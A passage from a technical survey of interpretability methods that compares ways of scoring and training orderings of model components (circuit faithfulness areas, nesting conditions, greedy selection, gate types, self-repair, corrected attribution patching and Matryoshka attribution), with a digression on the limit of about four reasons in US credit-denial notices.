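For the late curve, O − U is 0.01 and O + U is 0.05, so O is about 0.03 and U about 0.02. For the early curve, O is about 0 and U about 0.06. The late curve loses very little area even though its smallest circuits miss nearly all of the behaviour. The early curve loses more because it stays slightly below 1 over much longer stretches of the axis. Even if all overshoot were cut off at 1, the late curve would still score higher on a linear axis, at about 0.98 compared with 0.94 for the early curve. The early curve comes out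 ahead because of the logarithmic axis.

Overshoot matters much more on the twelve model-task pairs of the MIB benchmark, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their circuits with those released by Arora and colleagues. The released circuits had the higher CPR, and most of their lead came from the area above 1. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs was 1.0 for the released circuits and 9.1 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own, or an average CMD of about 0.92 against 0.24. The overshoot is less surprising given that Arora and colleagues train their ordering to make the logit difference as large as possible.

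An ordering can overshoot strongly and still start well. On the same twelve pairs, the average curve of the released circuits also rose earlier, and their recognition score for faithfulness was higher. On Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own fifteen model-task pairs, where the circuits contained only attention heads, the average curve for Arora and colleagues' method started below the others.

Unlike CPR and CMD, the recognition score neither rewards nor penalises overshoot. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3 gets the same score as one that matches the model. A high recognition score therefore shows that short circuits recover the behaviour, but not that they reproduce the model's level of performance.

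### Fixing the quality and comparing the sizes

A researcher can fix a target for faithfulness and record the smallest circuit that reaches it, instead of averaging faithfulness over circuit sizes. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used both approaches on the same pair of models and got conflicting results.

Elimadi tested whether adversarial training gives a model simpler circuits. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the input that make the model do worse, and the model learns to cope with them. Elimadi trained two versions of GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens, one in the standard way and one with such changes to the token embeddings. Both still gave the right name on more than 99% of prompts in the task with Mary and John. Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges by the absolute size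 of their EAP-IG scores and used 200 prompts to measure faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes, from a single edge to the full model.

| Summary of the two curves | Standard model | Robust model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area on a logarithmic axis | 0.87 | 0.60 | Standard |
| Edges needed for 70% faithfulness | 512 | 1,000 | Standard |
| Edges needed for 80% or 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Edges needed for 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | Robust |
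| Edges needed for 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | Robust |

Elimadi did not divide the areas in the table by the length of the axis, so a perfect curve would score about 10.4 rather than 1. The two models reach only 8% and 6% of that. They score so low because the axis starts at circuits with a single edge. Circuits of up to 32 edges take up a third of the axis, and their faithfulness lies between about −0.2 and −1.1 in both models. Elimadi suspects that ranking edges by absolute score adds harmful ones early. Nearly half of the standard model's lead comes from these small circuits, all of which do worse than a circuit with no edges.

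The results depend on the choice of axis. In GPT-2 small, the MIB benchmark begins at about 32 edges. A logarithmic axis starting there gives areas of 0.52 for the standard model and 0.50 for the robust one, this time out of 1. On a linear axis, Elimadi's raw measurements give 0.944 and 0.964, which puts the robust model ahead.

Elimadi argues that the area does not measure circuit size, because a set of edges that recovers less than 85% of the behaviour does not reproduce it well enough to count as a circuit. In this view, comparisons of the two models below that level are between fragments, and only the sizes needed to recover 85% or more show how large the mechanism is.

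This is reasonable if the question is how much of a model someone must understand to explain a behaviour. The standard model's best 128 edges have a faithfulness of 0.13, which is too low to explain how it chooses the name. But the 85% cut-off is also a choice, and it gives no credit to a set of edges that falls short of it but might still be useful. With 512 edges, the standard model recovers 73% of the behaviour and the robust one 61%. That difference matters to someone who can inspect or edit only 512 edges.

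Thresholds also exaggerate small differences when a curve is nearly flat. At 1,000 edges, faithfulness is 0.87 in the standard model and 0.91 in the robust one. The standard model needs 4,000 edges to reach 0.90, so a gap of 0.04 in faithfulness becomes a fourfold difference in size.

The result at 95% is also less secure because the robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 with 4,000 before returning to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit also had to stay above the target at every larger size, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. The result at 90% does not have this problem. All four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90%. After training on a second collection of text, the robust model again needed 1,000 and the standard model 4,000.

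### Credit denials and the limit of about four reasons

Which lengths deserve weight depends on how many components people will use, so none of these calculations can determine it. In one area, US regulators have said how many that is.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down a credit application to state its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A separate law requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

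These limits imply a very different weighting from any of the areas above. Only the set of reasons in the notice matters, so performance with half of the components is irrelevant, as is everything beyond the fourth or fifth. Even averaging performance over explanations of one to four components would not quite fit, because the applicant receives all the reasons at once.

The commentary also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to list every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. A list of four is therefore acceptable only if there was no fifth principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary does not prescribe a method of selection. One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the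 average of people who only just passed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use these notices to ask what could justify choosing one test of an explanation over another. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They call an explanation faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but this definition doesn't specify the claim. A list of features might be read as a claim that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. When a score covers several lengths, as the insertion area does, choosing the weight of each length is part of defining the test. Reasons for such choices can come from the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it.

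Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide it among several factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. In their example, the score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise it by 4 only when they occur together. Past late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

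The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Comparing this pair with two others shows what the notice does well and badly:

| Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both | Log-odds the two add by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, high credit use | 7 | 3 |
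| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 |

The first pair is the best possible pair for listing the factors that produce the most risk by themselves, but the second is better for showing the applicant what to correct. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the figure for credit use were a mistake, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4.

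They do not recommend ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get credit. They conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking for notices needs to explain why dividing joint effects among factors should decide what the applicant is told.

The length of the notice determines how much this disagreement matters. If the notice gave three reasons, the Shapley ranking would add one of the two interacting factors, and correcting all three would remove the whole 9.5. With four reasons, every ranking gives the same notice. Limiting the length makes the choice of test more important but provides no basis for choosing one.

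The rule has remained in force, but the guidance on it has changed. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the bureau withdrew guidance including its 2022 and 2023 circulars, which applied the requirement to complex algorithms. Changes to Regulation B in 2026 kept the duty to give reasons.

### What length does to readers

The advice about four reasons is a judgement about what helps people. Experiments with readers support it somewhat, though less than one might expect.

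In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use sets of written rules that supposedly explained a system's recommendations. The system recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter it. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated.

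An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that accuracy fell as explanations grew longer, both for meals and for medicines. The odds of a correct answer fell by only 1% to 2% for each additional line. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in all tasks and both settings. The number of components is therefore an imperfect measure of the effort needed to use an explanation. Four familiar items on a credit report may be easier to use than two features a reader must first learn to recognise.

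In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested short explanations in a more practical task. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some people could see how much each feature counted, while others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone.

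People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when that would have improved their estimates. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing serious mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual features, which suggests the extra detail had distracted people. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, those who saw all eight features and their weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

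Both studies give some support to short explanations, but neither tested a list that had been cut short. The two-feature model used only two features, so its short explanation was complete. The rules about aliens also contained everything needed to answer the questions. The results show that a short, complete explanation can be easier to use than a long, complete one, but not that the first four reasons out of forty are better for a reader than all forty.

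Earlier work that Lage and colleagues review comes closer to that question, with mixed results. Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete the explanations of a recommender system were, and found that completeness was important for understanding the system correctly. Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations from clinical decision support systems made users trust the systems more but also rely on them too much. Short explanations prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust somewhat.

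## When one ordering can be best at every length

The choice of weights matters only if different orderings are best at different lengths. An ordering whose first component is the best single component, whose first two are the best pair, and so on for every length, would score highest on a linear axis, a logarithmic axis or any other. Whether such an ordering exists depends on how the components combine.

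### The nesting condition

Let T_k be the best set of k components, meaning the set of that size with the highest performance when everything else is replaced. Møller and colleagues state the condition for input features as

T_k ⊂ T_(k+1) for every k.

For one ordering to be best at every length, the best pair must include the best single component, the best three must include the best pair, and so on. A model that meets this condition has a nested optimum. Møller and colleagues call the condition monotonicity, although it does not require performance to rise as components are added.

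They use it to show that maximising the insertion area gives the best set at every size:

1. Start with T₁ and add the one new member of each larger best set in turn. The first k components of this ordering are then exactly T_k.
2. No set of k components performs better than T_k, so no other ordering has a higher insertion curve at any point.
3. The insertion area is an average of those points, so this ordering has the largest possible area.
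4. Another ordering can equal that area only if it is equally good at every size.

The argument works for any positive weights, so if a model has a nested optimum, the choice of axis doesn't change which ordering is best. Conversely, if one ordering is best at every length, its prefixes form a nested series of best sets. Without a nested optimum, every ordering falls short at some length, and the weights determine the lengths at which the highest-scoring ordering does so.

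Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They also suggest that anyone who shows a single importance map for an input implicitly assumes the condition holds, because otherwise each k would need its own map. This goes a little too far, since a map that is slightly worse than the best at some sizes can still be useful. In practice, it matters how much worse a single ordering is.

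### Two small models without a nested optimum

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C. A alone recovers 0.5 of the behaviour, while B and C alone recover 0.1 each. A with either of the others recovers 0.55, but B and C together recover 0.9.

| k | Order A, B, C | Order B, C, A | Best set of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | B and C |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A, B and C |
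| Average | 0.683 | 0.667 | |

The best single component is A, but the best pair is B and C. The order A, B, C has the largest area of all six orderings, so a method that maximises area will choose it. Its first two components recover 0.55 of the behaviour, while B and C together recover 0.9. Someone who planned to inspect only two components would do much better with an ordering that starts with B and C, even though its area is lower.

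Small differences in weight can also change which ordering wins. B, C, A wins once the measurement at k = 2 counts about 15% more than the one at k = 1. This happens on a logarithmic axis from one to three components, which gives the middle measurement half of the total weight. On that axis, B, C, A scores 0.67 and A, B, C scores 0.62.

Interactions cause the failure in this model, but nesting can also fail when every component has a fixed effect. Møller and colleagues state that additivity implies their condition. This is correct if better means a higher output, because the best k components are then those with the k largest contributions. But their definition also allows quality to mean similarity to the original output, and additivity does not guarantee nesting under that measure.

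Take four components that contribute 4, 3, 3 and −4 to an output of 6, whatever else is present.

| k | Components with the highest output | Output | Components with the output closest to 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 7 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 4, 3, −4 | 3 |
| 4 | all | 6 | all | 6 |

The sets with the highest output are nested, but the sets that best match the full model are not. The pair 3 and 3 matches the full model exactly but leaves out the best single component, and the best set of three leaves out one of the 3s.

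Under CMD, which rewards a close match, a researcher who knows every component's effect exactly therefore still does not know how to sort them. For example, the MIB benchmark's order for CMD, by absolute value, can be 4, −4, 3, 3. This gives outputs of 4, 0, 3 and 6, whose distances from the final output of 6 add up to 11. Sorting by signed value does better, with a total distance of 7, and the best possible order, 4, 3, −4, 3, gives 6.

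### Choosing one component at a time

Greedy selection builds an ordering by repeatedly adding the component that improves performance most, given those already chosen. Suppose no sets tie and the optimum is nested, meaning that the best set of k + 1 components is always the best set of k plus one more. Greedy selection then finds the optimum, because it tries every possible addition at each step. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 10,440 tests, while testing every subset would take more than 10⁴³.

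A researcher can also work backwards, starting with the full model and repeatedly dropping the component whose removal does the least harm. With a nested optimum and no ties, both directions give the same ordering. In the first example above, forward selection starts with A, but backward selection drops A first and ends up with the ordering B, C, A. Such a disagreement is a sign that no ordering is best at every length, and checking for it takes fairly little compute.

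Greedy selection can still do well without a nested optimum. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a well-known guarantee in 1978 for performance measures that meet two conditions. Adding a component must never lower performance, and returns must diminish, which means that

gain from adding x to S ≥ gain from adding x to T, whenever T contains all of S.

Mathematicians call the second property submodularity. Let S be the set chosen so far and O the best set of k components. Adding all of O to S would give performance at least as high as O's. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each member of O to S separately sum to at least the gap in performance between S and O. O has only k members, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always below 1/e,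 or about 37%. The first k greedy choices therefore achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best k components could, and the same greedy ordering meets this guarantee at every length.

Even with diminishing returns, the best set of components of one size may not contain the best smaller set. Suppose there are six prompts. Component A lets a model answer prompts 1, 2, 4 and 5, B lets it answer 1, 2 and 3, and C lets it answer 4, 5 and 6. A is the best single component, with four correct answers, but B and C are the best pair, with six. Greedy selection takes A and then B or C, which gives five correct answers. That is 83% of the best result, above the 75% that greedy selection is guaranteed to reach for a pair.

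The guarantee fails completely when some components work only together. If B and C recover the whole behaviour as a pair but nothing separately, and A recovers 1% of it, greedy selection takes A first. Adding either B or C next brings no improvement, so the first two components selected recover 1%, while B and C would have recovered 100%. Harmful components, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, violate the other condition because adding them lowers performance.

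No efficient method is likely to find the best circuit in every network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* says without proof that testing combinations of components makes circuit discovery "an NP problem". In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a simple feed-forward network contains a circuit within a given size that reproduces its output on one input. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including many for which researchers have sought one for decades without success. Several kinds of approximation are also intractable.

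An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one part it cannot work without. Adolfi and colleagues show that this can be done in polynomial time, though the circuit may still be much larger than necessary. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they leave open whether the problem is hard for the networks people actually train. Matching a total can be hard even when components don't interact, because choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given value is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard in general.

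### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts the ways in which connections combine into three types of gate. In an AND gate, a component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The two usual single-component tests show different things about each gate:

| Gate with two inputs | Replace one input in the intact model | Restore one input in the emptied model | Smallest set that preserves the effect | Smallest set whose removal destroys it |
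|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect lost | No gain | Both inputs | Either input |
| OR | No change | Effect restored | Either input | Both inputs |
| ADDER | Part of the effect lost | Part of the effect restored | Both inputs | Both inputs |

A search that only replaces inputs in the intact model finds AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates. If it scores every connection separately, both inputs of an OR gate look useless. If it removes connections one after another, as ACDC does, it deletes the first input it tests and keeps the second, so which input remains depends on the order of the search.

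The gates also show why an ordering can be best at every length for one purpose but not for another. In the film review from earlier, "superb" and "wonderful" form an OR gate. The ordering "superb", "funny", "clever", "short", "wonderful" is a nested optimum for keeping words, since it is best at every length. No ordering is best at every length for removing words, because the most damaging single word to remove is "funny", which lowers the score to 0.8, while the most damaging pair is "superb" and "wonderful", which lowers it to 0.4.

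The three-component example has the opposite problem, because B and C behave much like an AND gate. No order for keeping components is best at every length, but removing B, then A, then C does the most damage at every length. Redundancy is therefore mainly a problem for orderings meant to show which components a model needs, while dependence between components is a problem for orderings meant to show which components are enough.

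To look for gates in GPT-2 small, the researchers ran two searches on the task with Mary and John. One replaced connections in the intact model, and the other restored them in the emptied model. They labelled connections found only by the first search AND, those found only by the second OR, and those found by both ADDER. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage.

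The OR result follows partly from the labelling, since a connection is labelled OR when the search that removes connections misses it. The AND and ADDER results are more informative. The labels also depend on the two circuits being about the same size, because surplus connections in one of them would get the wrong label.

The researchers compared the gates with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same role, while AND gates typically combined heads with different roles. This fits the idea that OR gates provide backups. It is unclear how common each type of gate is. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of all three, but a method that learns a mask over the connections produced far more ADDER connections.

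OR gates also make circuits less reproducible. The researchers ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the circuits. With circuits of 1,000 connections, the learned masks differed by about 90 more connections on average when the search only replaced inputs than when it combined both tests. For ACDC, the increase was about 22. Two equally good orderings may therefore have different components near the top only because of an arbitrary choice between interchangeable ones.

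### Self-repair and backup heads

Each input to an OR gate does the same thing whether or not the others are present, but in self-repair, later parts of the model change what they do once an earlier part is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

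Self-repair distorts scores that come from disabling one component at a time. Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later backup head adds 2.8, but only when the primary head is disabled. Disabling the primary head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so the head looks unimportant even though it adds 3 in the intact model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow a remedy from philosophical work on causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws.

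For a language model, this means holding some later components at their normal values while replacing the ones under test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the components held fixed witnesses. If M is the set under test, W is the set of witnesses and Y is the logit difference, the score is

Y(M normal, W normal) − Y(M replaced, W held at its normal values).

In the invented example, the backup stays at zero when the primary head is disabled, and the score is the full 3. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the score over many randomly chosen sets of witnesses.

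They applied this to the name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. When they scored each group by itself, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. When they held witnesses fixed, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. An ordering based on the first pair of scores would put the backups above the primary heads, which normally do the job.

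A score of 0.74 is surprisingly high for heads that are supposed to be idle. Either they already contribute in the intact model, or their replacement values, which come from a different prompt, push the model towards another name. The score does not distinguish between these explanations.

Describing the mechanism more accurately does not necessarily give a better ordering. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used witnesses when they trained orderings of attention heads. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed worsened the results for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, both for keeping the top heads and for removing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the effect of removing the top heads more specific to the task, but weakened that effect and lowered faithfulness.

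One likely reason is that the tests do not hold the rest of the model fixed. When an experimenter removes the top heads, other heads can compensate, so a good ordering for that test has to include these backups early. A score that rules out compensation better shows which heads produce the behavior in normal operation.

### More accurate scores for single components

Attribution patching, the gradient method behind EAP, adds estimation errors of its own. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct much of this error. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change made to it and M the performance measure. The true effect is

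M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ slope × δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first term is the usual estimate, which assumes that performance changes in a straight line. The second term corrects for curvature using H, which contains the second derivatives of M. If M is a² and a falls from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8. The slope at 3 is 6 and δ is −2, so the usual estimate is −12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4. Adding this to −12 gives the true effect of −8.

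In a real network, the correction needs one more backward pass. It leaves a smaller error that depends on how quickly the curvature changes. For large changes in activation, Zhang and Wang therefore divide δ into several steps and correct each one. The errors below are for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
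|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction works very well in some cases, but in Gemma 2 most of the error remains, and in Pythia a single step overshoots and makes the estimate much worse. The curvature depends on the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found it to be 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction based only on the component fails.

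Better estimates can move individual components many places up the ranking. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. This head's estimate had already been flagged as unreliable, based on the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. Correcting only the heads flagged this way gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

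All of this improves the estimate of what each component does by itself. In the model where B and C work as a pair, the exact single scores are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect correction would still put A first. When two components i and j change together, the same approximation contains a further term:

joint effect ≈ effect of i + effect of j + δᵢᵀH_ij δⱼ.

The two components contribute more together than separately if the last term is positive, as in an AND gate, and less if it is negative. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the amount of computation would grow with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 pairs of attention heads but more than 500 million pairs of edges.

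In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive a term of the same form for two edges that lead into one component. They conclude that the relevance of a connection cannot always be expressed as a separate score for each edge. They also trained a graph neural network, which can pass information between neighbouring edges, to recognise the edges of known circuits in small, partly artificial transformers. Its median area under the ROC curve on 16 unseen cases was 0.946. Scoring each edge only on its own features did nearly as well, with a median of 0.926. The artificial circuits may contain fewer backups than circuits in ordinary language models.

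A method can order components well without accurately estimating the effect of each one alone. GIM, which accounts for interactions inside attention heads, beat EAP-IG on CPR. But when Zhang and Wang measured how accurately GIM estimates the effect of each head alone, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

### Masks trained separately for different sizes

Interactions clearly occur in real models, but they may not be strong enough to change the best ordering much. The most direct evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who used two methods that learn a mask, which is a choice of components to keep, by gradient descent. They trained each mask separately, with its own setting for how many components to keep, and nothing forced a larger mask to contain a smaller one.

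For every pair of masks for the same model and task, they calculated

nestedness = components in both masks / components in the smaller mask,

and then averaged the results. A score of 1 means that every larger mask contains all the smaller ones. Over the twelve model-task pairs in the MIB benchmark, the average was 0.97 for a simple method called DBM and 0.90 for Node Pruning. Both methods scored 1.00 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads might have led one to expect trouble. The lowest scores, 0.90 and 0.80, were for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B.

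These figures suggest that a single ordering usually loses little, but they need to be compared with chance. If the larger mask keeps half of all components, a random smaller set would score 0.5 on average, and if it keeps 90%, a random set would score 0.9. Arora and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so the high averages may partly reflect large masks. Gradient descent may also keep finding the same good but imperfect set at different sizes and miss a better one with other components, so nested masks are weaker evidence than nested optima would be.

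A second result from the same work supports the view that nesting reduces performance only a little. Matryoshka attribution, which learns one ordering for all sizes, had an average CPR 0.21 higher than either collection of separately trained masks. It scored higher than DBM on all twelve pairs and higher than Node Pruning on ten, although training the separate masks took about 50 times as much computation. If very different components were best at different sizes, the separate masks should have been able to benefit from being trained independently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because each benchmark size used a mask no larger than the limit, and a size with no such mask was scored as zero.

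Both results are for whole attention heads and MLPs, and Arora and colleagues trained the masks to maximize the logit difference. Nesting may be less common among single edges or neurons, because more of them can replace or depend on one another. It may also be less common when the aim is to match the model's output, since nesting can then fail even when components don't interact. The masks select components to keep, so their nesting doesn't show that the best sets to remove are also nested. Interchangeable heads are the main obstacle to nesting in those sets.

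## Training an ordering so that every prefix performs well

Most of the methods described so far estimate each component's importance and sort the components by those estimates, without checking how the resulting prefixes perform. Researchers can instead search for an ordering, or train one, by running the model on prefixes and keeping the changes that improve the prefixes' performance.

### What scores with the right total leave open

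*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both linear and complete in the summing sense. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

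The theorem is that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer the model's behaviour. Neural networks easily meet this richness condition. The result covers three common uses of attributions: describing how the model behaves near an input, finding features it relies on for the wrong reasons, and working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

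The difficulty arises even with a single feature. Suppose one model outputs x and another outputs 3x − 2x². Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must score the feature 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and decreases the second. Linearity extends the problem to models that sum many such functions.

The theorem shows that a correct total guarantees little else. It is not about prefixes, and in these additive models sorting by the same scores gives the highest output at every length. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task concretely and then test it by running the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods.

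Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, look at orderings directly. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over sets of every size:

Shapley value = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_d) / d,

where Δⱼ is the feature's average contribution when it is the j-th to join. The equal weights follow from the requirement that the scores add up to the prediction, which an ordering doesn't need. Kwon and Zou therefore learn the weights from data, and judge an ordering by

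error = Σ |f(x) − expected output given only the top k features|, for k from 1 to d.

In one of their set-ups, the model is f = 0.5x₁ + x₂, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.1, the prediction is 1.1 and the Shapley values are about 1.59 and −0.49, so x₁ comes first. But someone who knows only x₁ would expect x₂ to be high as well and predict 2.2, an error of 1.1. Someone who knows only x₂ would predict 0.13, an error of 0.97, so putting x₂ first is slightly better.

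Kwon and Zou found that the Shapley value picks the wrong feature on a wider range of inputs as the correlation grows. The Shapley value also failed to give the lowest error in tests with 100 correlated features. On several real datasets, the top features under Kwon and Zou's learned weights reproduced the model's predictions better than the top features by Shapley value. These results depend on counting overshoot as an error. If a higher output were always better, x₁ would be the right first choice in the example.

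### Searching for the ordering that scores best

If a formula scores explanations, a computer can search for the explanation with the best score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses this approach to choose important words. It scores sufficiency and comprehensiveness over explanations that cover between 5% and 50% of the tokens, and searches for words that do well on each.

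*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which builds several orderings in parallel. At each step it extends the orderings by one feature and keeps only the most promising. If it keeps just one, this is greedy selection. Even greedy selection clearly beat LIME, the best conventional method in the comparison, on the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The search was also more than ten times faster, and keeping more than ten orderings improved the results little.

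The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these two metrics as measures of quality has no reason to avoid searching for the best value directly. Conversely, if a search finds explanations that score well but seem wrong for some other reason, the metrics were incomplete.

Direct search becomes impractical for large sets of components. Greedily ordering all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, for example, would take about 528 million tests. Gradient descent avoids this search because one backward pass gives the direction in which to change every score at once.

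### How Matryoshka attribution learns one ordering

Arora and colleagues published Matryoshka attribution in September 2026, naming it after Russian nesting dolls. The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only a list of scores, one for each component. All scores start at zero. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, with every value from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
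2. Draw a prompt and its counterfactual partner.
3. Turn the scores into a soft mask, which assigns each component a share between 0 and 1. The shares add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt. A component with a share of 0.7 passes on 70% of what it computes, plus 30% of its activation from the counterfactual prompt.
5. Measure the logit difference, and use a backward pass to find how each score should change to increase it.
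6. Update the scores and start again with a new k.

The share of component i is

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c_k), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where sᵢ is the component's score. The constant c_k is the same for all components, and a numerical search finds the value that makes the shares add up to k. Three components with invented scores of 2, 0 and −2 get these shares:

| Component | Score | Share at k = 1 | Share at k = 2 |
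|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

A larger budget k requires a larger c_k, which raises every component's share, and the components keep the same order at every k. At test time, the soft mask becomes a hard one that keeps the top k components whole and replaces the rest.

The random budget trains short and long prefixes together. Earlier methods that learn masks add a penalty for keeping too many components and need a new training run for each size. Matryoshka attribution needs no penalty, because the budget sets the size. If no ordering is best at every length, training produces scores that compromise between lengths, depending on how often each budget k is drawn.

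For plain gradient descent, the change in a score has the form

change in sᵢ ∝ αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) × (benefitᵢ − average benefit),

where the benefit is how quickly performance would improve if the component's share rose. A component moves up only if restoring it helps more than average. The factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) is largest for components near the cut-off. At k = 1 in the table, it is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for C, so the same benefit moves C's score only a fifth as far.

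The benefit of including a component also depends on which other components are present. Tests of single components miss pairs that work only together. A soft mask helps with these pairs because it includes part of each component. Raising the share of one makes the other more useful, so both shares can rise.

### From integrated gradients to a trained ordering

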